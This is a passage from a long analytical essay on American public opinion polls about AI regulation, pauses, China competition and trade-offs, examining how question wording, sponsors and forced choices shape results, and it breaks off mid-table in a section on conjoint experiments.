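Two polls from early 2023 differed even more. In January, Monmouth University found that 9 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. In April, the research organisation Rethink Priorities put the figure at 48 percent. Part of the gap arose because many more people in Monmouth's poll gave a middle answer, but even among those who took a side, 18 percent were optimists in Monmouth's poll and 61 percent in Rethink Priorities'. Rethink Priorities points out that Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves",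 which may have made people imagine something hostile.

Monmouth's respondents were less supportive of regulation than Rethink Priorities' respondents, which suggests that the description did not simply frighten people. When asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, 55 percent said yes in Monmouth's poll, compared with 70 percent in Rethink Priorities' poll. The samples came from different places, and ChatGPT was spreading quickly between the two polls, so no single cause probably accounts for both gaps.

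### Whether AI is moving too fast

Answers to questions about speed vary less, but they still differ between polls. In September 2026, 64 percent of respondents to an AP-NORC poll said "too quickly", while only half of voters said AI was moving too fast in another poll that month, reported by Gold (2026) in *The public wants a say in AI development*. In May, 71 percent had said so in an Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). A Fox News poll that asked about the use of AI, not its development, found that about 60 percent of voters thought it was moving too quickly, 30 percent thought the pace was right and 6 percent thought it was too slow.

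Some of this variation may reflect real changes of mind, since Gallup found that Americans became more negative about AI in 2026 after two years of becoming more positive. Some comes from which answers a survey offers. In a 2023 survey that let people say they weren't sure, 49 percent said "too fast" and 19 percent weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, 60 percent said "too fast". In the polls that break down the other answers, only 8, 6 and 2.5 percent said "too slow". A politician could safely conclude that few voters want AI to go faster, but not that two thirds want it to go slower.

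Answers about how much to regulate AI are more sensitive to wording. When Annenberg asked about the government's record, 8 percent said it had regulated AI too much. Stanford HAI reports a survey that asked about future federal regulation, in which 27 percent of Americans said it would go too far, 41 percent said it would not go far enough, and more than a third were unsure. These answers are compatible if some people think that Congress has done little so far but will overreach once it acts.

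### Polls on a pause

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause development of their largest systems for at least six months. In early April, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans whether they supported such a pause, and 69 percent did. The question described the letter and quoted the signers' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", but gave no argument against a pause.

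Critics complained that the question was loaded, so a few days later YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 people to one of three versions: the proposal alone, the original wording, or the original wording plus critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large benefits. Rethink Priorities then surveyed 2,444 people with its own version, telling them that "some" technology leaders wanted a pause and others disagreed. It also offered a neutral answer, which 20 percent chose.

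Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey about such a pause from the summer of 2025. Its 1,509 respondents read that some experts wanted to pause work on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place".

| Poll | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
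| YouGov, early April 2023 | For a pause | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | None | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | For a pause | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | For and against | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | For and against | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Some experts propose it | 67% | 16% | 81% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with about 330 people per version, two groups could differ by 7 points by chance, so the test would have missed a modest effect. Support differed more between two uses of the original question than between the different wordings. It was 69 percent at the start of April and 61 percent a week later, when the question followed a different set of questions. By the summer, a survey for the Sentience Institute, a think tank, had repeated the original question and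 again found 69 percent support.

Support leads opposition by at least two to one in every row, so people aren't simply following whichever argument the pollster supplies. It is less clear what they support, because the length of the pause seems to make little difference. A six-month pause drew between 51 and 69 percent support, and an open-ended pause until regulation arrives drew 67 percent. The Future of Life Institute, which led the 2023 letter, found 64 percent in favour of an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, which might never happen. Perhaps most supporters would accept a pause of any length, or perhaps they hear "pause" and ignore the rest of the sentence. A split-sample test that varied only the length would distinguish these explanations. The second would count as incoherence, because the length of a pause determines most of its downsides.

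A yes-or-no question also doesn't show which option people like best. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 47 percent wanted to slow down and 30 percent wanted to stop. Many of the 47 percent would presumably say yes to a pause if the only alternative were to carry on as before. Their answers would be consistent, because they would be picking their second choice when their first wasn't offered.

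If people's preferences over Quinnipiac's options fit a line from strict to lax, Duncan Black's theorem implies that the option favoured by the person in the middle would win a head-to-head majority vote against any other. That person wants to slow down, so slowing down would beat both a stop and anything laxer.

### Respondents who agree with both sides

Some people agree with any statement a survey gives them, out of politeness or to finish sooner. This agreement bias is a particular concern in surveys about AI because so many questions invite respondents to approve of a safeguard. Pollsters can detect it by asking about the same opinion with two opposite statements.

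Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used a mid-2023 survey in which 1,099 American adults rated their agreement with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and, separately, with the same sentence beginning "I oppose". The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Someone who gives 6 to one statement should give 2 to the other, so consistent answers add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 for support and 3.40 for opposition, which add up to 8.30. If a tendency to agree with statements inflated both averages equally, it added 0.15 to each, and true support would be about 4.75, still well above the neutral score of 4.

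*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 71 percent agreed with the supporting statement and 37 percent with the opposing one. These add up to 108 percent, so at least 8 percent agreed with both, and as many as 37 percent could have. These bounds are approximate because the figures leave out people with no opinion, as *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) explains. The number of real supporters depends on how many people agreed with both statements.

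| Agreed with both | Only supported | Only opposed | Agreed with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 63% | 29% | 0% |
| 20% | 51% | 17% | 12% |
| 37% | 34% | 0% | 29% |

In every row, people who only supported the regulation outnumber people who only opposed it by 34 points, because anyone who agreed with both statements adds one to each total and leaves the gap unchanged. Agreement bias therefore can't have created the lead, but it could have created the majority, since only about a third of people in the bottom row are consistent supporters.

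Another number in Bullock and colleagues' paper makes the bottom row very unlikely. They reversed the scores on the opposing statement and combined the two statements with a third, about public campaigns to slow AI. The index's reported reliability of 0.77 implies that the three items correlated at about 0.53 on average. If everyone who opposed the regulation had also supported it, the reversed item would have correlated negatively with the supporting statement, and probably with the third item too, so the average could hardly have exceeded 0.33. The actual average was well above that, so most people must have noticed that the two statements conflicted.

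Agreeing with both statements can reflect mixed preferences rather than carelessness, and Bullock and colleagues included both to allow for this. A person might support slower development of weapons systems while opposing rules that delay medical software. Survey respondents also don't simply agree with every statement. In one Rethink Priorities survey, they tended to disagree with a statement in favour of accelerating AI and to agree that AI poses a significant danger. Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey of about 5,600 adults again found negative views of acceleration among Democrats and independents.

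YouGov's April 2023 poll found a clearer failure of logic. Early in the poll, 43 percent of people said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, but 66 percent later said the same about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone worried about the specific disaster should also be worried about the general one, so at least 23 percent gave inconsistent answers. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Zaller and Feldman's theory suggests a kinder explanation, that people answered the general question before nuclear weapons had come to mind, and that many would probably have revised their answer if they could have gone back.

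Concern about AI changed less in the same poll. YouGov first asked about extinction from AI straight after a question that mentioned the open letter's "profound risks". In the new version, it moved the extinction question to the end, listed AI among nine possible causes and let people say extinction was impossible. Both times, 46 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned.

### Reminders about China

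America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people the same question before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States fell from 66 to 50 percent, while the share who preferred policies that allow it rose from 19 to 33 percent.

At least 16 percent of respondents must have changed their answer. They may have done so because they learned about the possible downsides of a limit. But they heard only one side's reason, just before answering, and could easily guess what the pollster wanted to know. No comparison group answered twice without the China questions in between, so the 14-point change includes any effect of being asked twice. In a fair test, pollsters would also remind another group about catastrophic risk and check whether opinion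 moved as far in the opposite direction.

Competition with China seems to sway people less when a question gives a reason for each side. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favored developing AI carefully to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 favored developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. By comparison, 6 in 10 of those who took a side in the second round from America's New Majority Project preferred limits. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* also reports that in April 2026 most voters chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

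These questions also differ in other ways. "Careful" is a more attractive word than "limit", and the Fox question offered no rule to object to. Still, more respondents chose limits or caution than the alternative every time, including in a poll by a project that warns against restricting AI. A campaign focused only on China could shrink the majority for limits, and perhaps end it if supporters of limits didn't respond.

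America's New Majority Project also found that 74 percent of Americans do not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. So people may accept slower progress in principle if China slows down as well, but doubt that any treaty could make China do so.

### Polls that advocates pay for

Much of this evidence comes from organisations with a position to promote. The Cicero Institute, a think tank that warns against overregulation, paid for its poll *Voters Weigh in on AI and America's Future*, which surveyed 1,170 likely voters in February 2025. The poll asked whether it should be "easier or more difficult" for companies to develop AI that helps find cures for rare diseases, and repeated the question for AI that lowers the price of groceries, utilities and gasoline. Neither question mentioned what might go wrong if development became easier.

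The Future of Life Institute asked about a pause until advanced AI is proven safe, and about "slow, heavily regulated" development, which 73 percent favoured. This poll omits a drawback on the other side, that a pause might delay those same cures. The same person could consistently agree with both polls, and a reader who saw only one would get a poor idea of that person's views.

Sponsors with opposing politics get fairly similar results when they ask similar questions. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll in 2023. The Benton Institute reports that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In a more detailed version of the question, support for speeding up rose to 15 percent, while support for slowing down stayed at 72 percent. America's New Majority Project, which is on the other side of the debate, initially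 found 66 percent for limits and 19 percent against. This result is more believable because it went against the group's own position.

A poll's subject can matter more than its sponsor. The Future of Life Institute asked about the human-level and more capable systems that leading companies hope to build, and only 5 percent of respondents wanted advanced AI developed "as quickly as possible". America's New Majority Project asked about AI in general. Before its questions about China, 19 percent of respondents favoured rapid development, and after them a third chose almost the same phrase as the one in the Institute's poll. Advocates can also introduce bias by choosing which results to publicise, which readers can't detect from the wording of the questions.

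### What arguments and discussion change

A survey question can hold only a sentence or two of argument. Longer exposure to arguments might settle people's views or just push them towards the speaker's. Experiments on narratives about automation offer some evidence. Bullock and colleagues cite one in which a focus on job replacement raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

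*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed the same anonymous survey before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to Soares for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

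People estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, and the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people (54 of 89) didn't change their estimate, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent.

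Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 9 gave a higher probability after the event and none gave a lower one. If they had been answering at random, like the people with no opinion in Converse's model, increases and decreases should have been about equally common, and the chance of all nine changes being increases would be 1 in 512. Estimates rose by an average of 10 points among people with moderate familiarity and 3 points among those with a great deal. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them. Estimates had not differed significantly by familiarity before the event, but afterwards the newcomers were more worried than the others.

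This fits the theory that answers depend on the considerations people have in mind, because newcomers start with few and an hour's talk adds many. It doesn't show that the newcomers' later views were better informed, or that they lasted beyond the evening. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, one of the researchers was the main speaker, and some people may have felt they ought to say they were persuaded. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 did not complete the second. The study also had no group that heard an equally able speaker argue that the danger is small.

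A deliberative poll deals with several of these problems. Organisers survey a random sample of the public. Participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the subject in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the same survey again. The second survey estimates what the public would think if it had time to consider the subject. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum of this kind on generative AI in 2023, with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, but it focused on how chatbots should behave rather than on the choice between safety, progress, jobs and a national lead in AI.

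Discussion might also make a majority's preferences more coherent without making people agree. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) tested this with data from deliberative polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They looked for the order of options along a line that made the most people's rankings meet Black's condition, which is that people like options less the further they lie from a favourite. The larger the share of people who fit one line, the less likely a majority cycle becomes. That share tended to rise after deliberation, especially on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase.

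Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose votes on three AI bills formed a cycle, show how discussion can remove one. When three options are arranged on a line, a ranking fits the line as long as it doesn't put the middle option last. Ana ranks permits last, Ben ranks standards last and Cleo ranks retraining last, so one voter's ranking doesn't fit, whichever bill is in the middle. Suppose a discussion persuades all three that the bills run from protecting the public to helping the industry, with retraining in between. Cleo still wants permits most, but now prefers retraining to standards. The voters still have three different first choices, but retraining now beats standards with the votes of Ben and Cleo, and beats permits with the votes of Ana and Ben, so the chair can no longer decide the result by choosing the order of voting.

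## Surveys that force a choice between goals

Pollsters have two ways to stop respondents from asking for everything at once. They can name a particular drawback of a goal, usually in a clause that begins "even if", and see who still supports it. Or they can use a forced choice, asking people to pick between two goals or policies. A set of forced choices can show how people rank several options and whether anyone's ranking is circular.

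### Fathom's three stages

Fathom, an American nonprofit that works on AI governance, used both methods on the same people. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds*, Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online for Fathom between 29 January and 4 February 2026.

In Fathom's *AI Governance*, respondents first rated 20 principles for a good future with AI. Ninety percent called child safety "very important", and accountability for harm and verifiable standards also ranked near the top. Far fewer gave that rating to community input in decisions about AI (43 percent), cheaper AI for schools and nonprofits (40 percent) or government-built AI infrastructure (36 percent). So respondents distinguished between the principles rather than calling everything very important, which is the usual worry about ratings.

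Respondents then rated principles that were presented with drawbacks, such as accountability "even if this creates liability risks for companies" and verification "even if it slows innovation". Fathom reports that support barely changed, with 87 percent still considering accountability important and 86 percent verification.

Those totals could hide some movement because they combine the strongest answer with weaker ones, so someone who went from "very important" to a milder answer would still count as a supporter. Respondents had also just rated the same principles with no downsides mentioned, and some may have repeated their answers to seem consistent. It also matters who bears the downside. Legal liability falls on AI companies, and a person who thinks companies should pay for the harm they cause may see liability as the purpose of accountability. Slower innovation is closer to a real sacrifice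 for the public.

In the last stage, people chose between principles. Sixty-six percent preferred to make sure that work keeps its meaning and economic security, while 23 percent preferred to let market forces decide. People favored shared decisions about AI over leaving decisions to companies by 53 percent to 35. They also favored public AI infrastructure over private companies by 50 percent to 37, although it had come near the bottom of the ratings. A rating measures how much people care about something, so they can rate public infrastructure low and still prefer it to the alternative.

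The closest result was on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual work. On this question, 49 percent chose international coordination on AGI and 41 percent chose full American control over the country's own AI. By contrast, when Fathom mentioned no trade-off, 83 percent supported slowing AGI development until people understand the risks better. Axios reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 percent when it would require the United States to cede control.

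Eighty-three percent wanted to slow AGI and 47 percent supported international cooperation, so if everyone answered these questions, at least 36 percent wanted to slow AGI but did not support cooperation. Those views can be coherent, because these respondents might want American rules for American companies, or doubt that China would keep its side of a deal, as most respondents to America's New Majority Project did.

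The 49 percent and the 34 percent are harder to reconcile. People who chose coordination over full American control had apparently accepted some loss of control. Yet at least 15 percent of respondents chose coordination but withheld their support when Fathom spelled out the loss. Some may have preferred coordination to full American control without liking either. Others may have pictured coordination as mutual limits, but the loss of control as foreign officials giving orders.

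Fathom concludes in its executive summary that Americans want safeguards, but "not at the cost of speed, control, or American leadership". The survey supports the claim about control but contradicts the one about speed, since 86 percent valued verification even if it slowed innovation. Fathom also found the public split on whether products should pass a child-safety check before launch or launch sooner under continued monitoring. But both options protect children, and someone who chose monitoring may believe that tests before launch miss too much.

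Philanthropists fund Fathom, which refuses donations from companies, including the leading AI laboratories. But Fathom promotes independent verification of AI products, and it publicised the survey in *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* while state lawmakers were considering bills to set up a verification system. That is a reason to be wary of the verification result in particular, although Quinnipiac found equally strong support for independent standards.

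### Three policies, two at a time

The pro-regulation AI Policy Institute ran a survey that comes close to the transitivity test. On 10 and 11 June 2026 it questioned 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, giving less weight to those who failed attention checks. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), gives a margin of error of 4.2 points and reports that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023.

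Voters compared three policies. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including safeguards against bioweapons and AI that evades human control. A ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. With no regulation, AI developers would face no additional rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.

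| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Standards beat both alternatives, so they are the majority winner. The undecided voters could not have changed that. If all of them had joined the losing side in each contest, standards would still have beaten the ban 66 to 34, and the ban would still have beaten no regulation 63 to 37. The majority ranks standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. Because this ranking contains no cycle, a chair who controlled the voting order could not change the result.

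AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* repeats the first pairing and reports that voters preferred standards to no regulation by 81 to 6 in states with competitive Senate races and by 81 to 8 in toss-up House districts.

An option can win a majority in each comparison without being most people's first choice. By the overlap bound, between 44 and 66 percent of voters chose standards both times. At most 21 percent can have the ban as their first choice, and at most 8 percent can have no regulation as theirs. So standards are the most common first choice, but possibly not the first choice of a majority.

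An individual voter's answers can be circular in two ways:

- She prefers standards to the ban, the ban to no regulation, and no regulation to standards. Only 8 percent preferred no regulation to standards, so at most 8 percent can have answered like this.
- She prefers standards to no regulation, no regulation to the ban, and the ban to standards. Only 17 percent preferred no regulation to the ban, so at most 17 percent can have answered like this.

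Nobody can give both patterns, so at most 25 percent of voters gave circular answers. The true figure could be zero.

The share of voters who gave circular answers is probably much nearer to zero than to 25 percent. A firm opponent of regulation picks "no regulation" both times, so they are consistent even though they are counted in both the 8 percent and the 17 percent. If everyone in the 8 percent is like that, only the other 9 percent of voters could have given a circular answer, and many of them may rank standards first, no regulation second and the ban last.

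The 25 percent expected from coin-tossing is a poor benchmark because coin-tossers would have split evenly on each question, and the voters did not. A fairer comparison keeps the actual results for each question but assumes that each voter's answers were independent of one another. About 6 percent of voters would then give circular answers (0.66 × 0.63 × 0.08 for the first pattern plus 0.78 × 0.17 × 0.21 for the second). The institute could find the actual share by counting the voters who gave circular answers.

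These limits apply only if the same people answered all three questions. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) marks some questions as answered by only part of the sample, and these three are not marked. However, the institute did use split samples for some topics. If it had asked each question of a different group, the majority's ranking would still hold, but we could infer nothing about how individuals rank the goals.

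Responses look less consistent when compared with another of the institute's polls. In AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 80 percent of voters picked mandatory standards from four approaches. A consistent person who picks standards from that list should also pick them over any single alternative on it, so the share should not be lower when the only alternative is a ban. Yet in the June poll, 66 percent chose standards over a ban. The likely reason is that the alternatives differed. The four-way question offered a pause on the technology as a whole, whereas the June ban would have stopped only systems more powerful than today's, which is easier to support.

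None of these three questions mentions slower progress, higher costs or China, although the institute describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". The description of mandatory standards names the disasters they are meant to prevent, but the description of no regulation includes no benefits. A defender of light regulation could fairly object that the 78 to 8 result measures the appeal of a policy described without its drawbacks.

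Other questions in the survey did include objections. One described a bill that would require safety tests before companies release the most powerful systems, and included opponents' argument that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Voters supported it by 71 percent to 13. Support was weakest, at 59 percent to 23, for government testing focused on national security, which the question said critics warned could slow American AI development. The proposals also differed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop from 78 percent the objections caused. Support for oversight still exceeded opposition by more than two to one on each question.

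### How a ban can lose 19 points without anyone being inconsistent

The institute used the same method for data centres. When the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent of voters wanted to ban new data centres from their community and 21 percent would allow them. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety requirements and other guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent chose the regulated data centre. The description of the ban was identical in both questions.

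Both of the institute's results are compatible with voters having consistent preferences, including the fifth who might seem not to know what they think. Someone with a fixed ranking can choose differently when the options change. For example, a diner who prefers soup to salad, and salad to nothing, will order salad only when there is no soup. The table shows one way 100 consistent voters could have produced both results.

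| Voters | Their view | Ban or unregulated centre | Ban or regulated centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Want no data centre | Ban | Ban |
| 19 | Want one only if it is regulated | Ban | Regulated centre |
| 21 | Would take either kind over a ban | Unregulated centre | Regulated centre |
| 7 | Unsure unless it is regulated | Not sure | Regulated centre |
| 15 | Unsure in any case | Not sure | Not sure |

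The ban gets 57 votes in one column and 38 in the other because of the 19 people in the second row, who rank the regulated centre first, the ban second and the unregulated centre last. The real voters may have divided differently, but the published shares are possible even if every voter's preferences are consistent.

When a question names no alternative, people have to imagine one. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), 65 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community and 11 percent supported one. The 65 percent is closer to the 57 percent than to the 38, which might mean that most people picture a data centre without special rules. But the poll came three months after the institute's and allowed a neutral answer. Voters deciding on a data centre ballot measure must also work out for themselves what will happen if the measure fails.

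It is less obvious why rules for AI would make people more willing to accept a building. UMass Poll's respondents gave several reasons for their opposition, including the use of natural resources, disruption, utility bills and distrust of AI. Safety rules for the software would help only with the distrust. The institute's guardrails also included retraining for workers, so some people may have switched because of jobs. A version of the question with only the safety rules would show how much those rules contributed.

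AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* also oversells the result by presenting the regulated data centre as having majority support, when it had a majority only against an unregulated one. It got 47 percent against the ban, and its lead was just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Democrats split evenly, with 44 percent for each option.

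### Safety or the national lead

In two more of the institute's questions, most voters ranked continued AI progress below another goal. In one, 71 percent put a higher priority on keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 percent chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. In the other, 69 percent wanted the government to focus on safety review, and 19 percent wanted it to focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly. To learn whether voters rank strategic advantage above safety, a pollster would have to make them choose between the two.

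Gallup came close to forcing a choice between goals in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to keep the United States ahead in AI and other technologies. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

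At least 59 percent of adults therefore wanted both the rules and the lead. This is much higher than the 11 percent minimum from combining Annenberg's and Pew Research Center's figures, partly because Gallup's 79 percent includes people for whom the lead is less than a top priority. The sponsor had no obvious reason to want a result that favours rules over speed. But the question combined safety with data security, so the 80 percent would include people who care only about data security. It also asked about maintaining rules, wording that favours people who like things as they are. And respondents who expected America to stay ahead at a slower pace could choose the rules without expecting to lose the lead.

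In April 2026, Change Research, a polling company that works for Democratic and progressive clients, asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Most did, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority supported stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive. Most also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's development of AI.

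The voters in the 2025 survey show how a public with several goals might be coherent. They wanted the national lead, but most would give up some of it for safety. Together with the institute's results, this suggests a majority ranking of three of the four goals, with safety first, the national lead second and continued progress third. Gallup's finding that people prefer safety to speed fits that order, so there is no sign of a cycle. But the polls were worded differently, and none compared job protection with safety or the national lead. Fathom found that people preferred active support for workers to leaving them to adapt to the market, by 59 percent to 32, but a voter can want such support at any speed of AI development.

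A Fox News poll, run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, also found that voters put safety ahead of progress. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 80 percent of voters thought regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest and 19 percent chose promoting innovation. The poll sampled 1,002 voters at random from a national voter file, so the result does not depend on volunteers from online panels. Its weakness is the phrase "public interest", which is hard to oppose and could cover anything from fraud to extinction.

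The public's ranking varies with age. In the Fox News poll, 88 percent of voters aged 65 and over put the public interest first, compared with 66 percent of those under 30. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65 percent of all voters but only half of those under 35 preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones. Younger adults may care more about progress itself or worry less about the risks. Fear of China probably doesn't explain the age gap, since younger adults also attach the least importance to the national lead.

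Republicans are also divided. Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* reports a May 2026 poll in which 2024 Trump voters chose between making sure AI is safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster, and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even if that means fewer safeguards. Among Trump voters who don't identify with the MAGA movement, 54 percent chose safety. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42 percent choosing each option.

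This is a better question than most because each option has a visible downside. It was also put to a group that should be unusually receptive to the argument about China, because the Trump administration has made that argument central to its AI policy. Even in this group, speed only tied with the alternative. Just 13 percent of all Trump voters wanted the government to stay out and let the market decide.

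MAGA voters were also more likely than other Trump voters to think the administration had done enough to secure the American lead, by 55 percent to 43. If people were weighing safety against the fear of losing that lead, those who felt most secure should have been the most willing to give up some of it for safeguards. The poll found the opposite, which suggests that some MAGA voters were showing support for the president's approach as much as judging the trade-off. Politico's figures can't prove this, because the two groups may also differ in how dangerous they think AI is.

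### Why Fathom and Change Research seem to disagree

Fathom concludes that people want AI they can trust, but not if it means losing American leadership, whereas Change Research concludes that most voters would accept that tradeoff.

Change Research and Fathom asked about different sacrifices. Change Research asked about rules the United States would set for itself that might let China overtake it. Fathom asked whether the United States should share control with other countries. A voter could accept second place but refuse to let foreign governments help write American rules. Another might care most about staying ahead and welcome international coordination because it would slow China down too. Fathom's question therefore measures attachment to national control rather than the desire to be ahead.

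In a Fox News poll, voters said by 80 to 19 that AI regulation should put the public interest ahead of innovation, but they split 51 to 49 on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulation or act independently. At least 29 percent must have wanted both to put the public first and to act alone. About 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination, and about 6 in 10 Republicans chose independence. Fathom likewise found that Republicans were the only group to favour national control.

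Support for cooperation itself varies a great deal with what a question asks people to accept.

| Source | What cooperation meant | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Developing AI with allies, not alone | 61% | 14% |
| AI Policy Institute | Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% |
| Balara | Coordinating on regulation, not acting independently | 51% | 49% |
| Fathom | Coordinating on AGI, not keeping full US control | 49% | 41% |
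| Axios, on Fathom's survey | Cooperation that requires ceding US control | 34% | Not reported |

The first row combines the 42 percent who wanted to work with a broad group of allies and friendly countries and the 19 percent who preferred a smaller group of the closest allies. The rows differ partly because their shares of undecided people differ, and almost nobody in the Fox News poll declined to choose. Among those who took a side, 68 percent supported shared standards in the AI Policy Institute's survey and 54 percent supported coordination in Fathom's.

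The institute's question is informative because it included opponents' argument that international agreements could slow American progress while adversaries like China continue without restrictions. Republicans still supported shared standards by 49 percent to 33. The question also compared the standards to existing agreements on aviation and nuclear technology and mentioned coordination with allies, both of which make cooperation sound ordinary. People seem able to support cooperation even after hearing the objection about China, provided that it doesn't sound like surrendering control.

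Wording therefore explains most of the apparent disagreement, but perhaps not all of it. Change Research surveyed registered voters, while Fathom surveyed the general public. Fathom's respondents also seem fairly positive about AI. Axios reports that 40 percent were excited about it, 23 percent were concerned and 35 percent felt both. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 56 percent were concerned and 18 percent were excited. The option to answer "both" explains some of that difference, but people who like AI may also be more willing to protect the country's freedom to develop it.

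A split-sample test could settle this. One random group would consider a safety rule that might make the United States lose its lead, and another would consider the same rule but with the United States giving up some control to an international body. If support fell only in the second group, politicians would know that voters object to the treaty rather than the safety rule.

### Costs without a size

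Fathom's phrase "even if it slows innovation" doesn't specify how long the delay would be, and neither does Quinnipiac's similar phrase. Suppose that 20 of 100 voters would accept no delay for the sake of safety rules, 30 would accept up to three months, 30 up to two years, and 20 a delay of any length. If they all pictured a one-month delay when polled, 80 would support the rules. If the law then delayed new models by a year, only 50 would still support it, and if it delayed them by three years, only 20 would. Support would fall without any voter changing their mind, because the poll measured support for a shorter delay than the law imposed.

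The downsides in these questions are also hypothetical. A respondent can agree to rules "even if" they slow development while privately believing that they won't. Her answer then shows only that she wants safety when she expects to give up nothing for it, as almost everyone does. Change Research's wording has this problem too, because it says only that the United States might lose its lead. If politicians pass a law based on such answers, support may shrink once a particular medicine arrives late or a Chinese company releases the best model.

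Opponents of regulation can't assume that support for it would shrink, however. There is some evidence in the Fathom survey that people take in the drawbacks they read about. The condition about ceding control lowered support for cooperation by 13 points, which wouldn't have happened if respondents had skipped every added condition. Support for verification held steady despite the mention of slower innovation, which suggests that respondents either found slower innovation acceptable or found it too vague to worry about.

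Pollsters could separate those explanations by varying the length of the delay, as they could with a pause. If support stayed at 86 percent for every length, people might simply have ignored the number. To help check this, pollsters could present another group with a drawback that people have already shown they dislike, such as letting another country have a say over American models.

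## Conjoint experiments on how to regulate AI

Fathom and Change Research asked different people different questions, so it is unclear which difference explains their conflicting results. Conjoint experiments reduce this ambiguity by randomly varying the features of proposals. Researchers show respondents pairs of proposals and use thousands of their choices to estimate how much each feature matters.

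Market researchers were the first to adopt conjoint analysis, using it to learn why shoppers prefer one product to another. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto set out a fully randomised version for political scientists in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). Many researchers now use it to study how voters weigh candidates who differ in several respects.

### How one comparison works

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to study what kind of AI regulation people in seven countries prefer. A respondent might see this pair:

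| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
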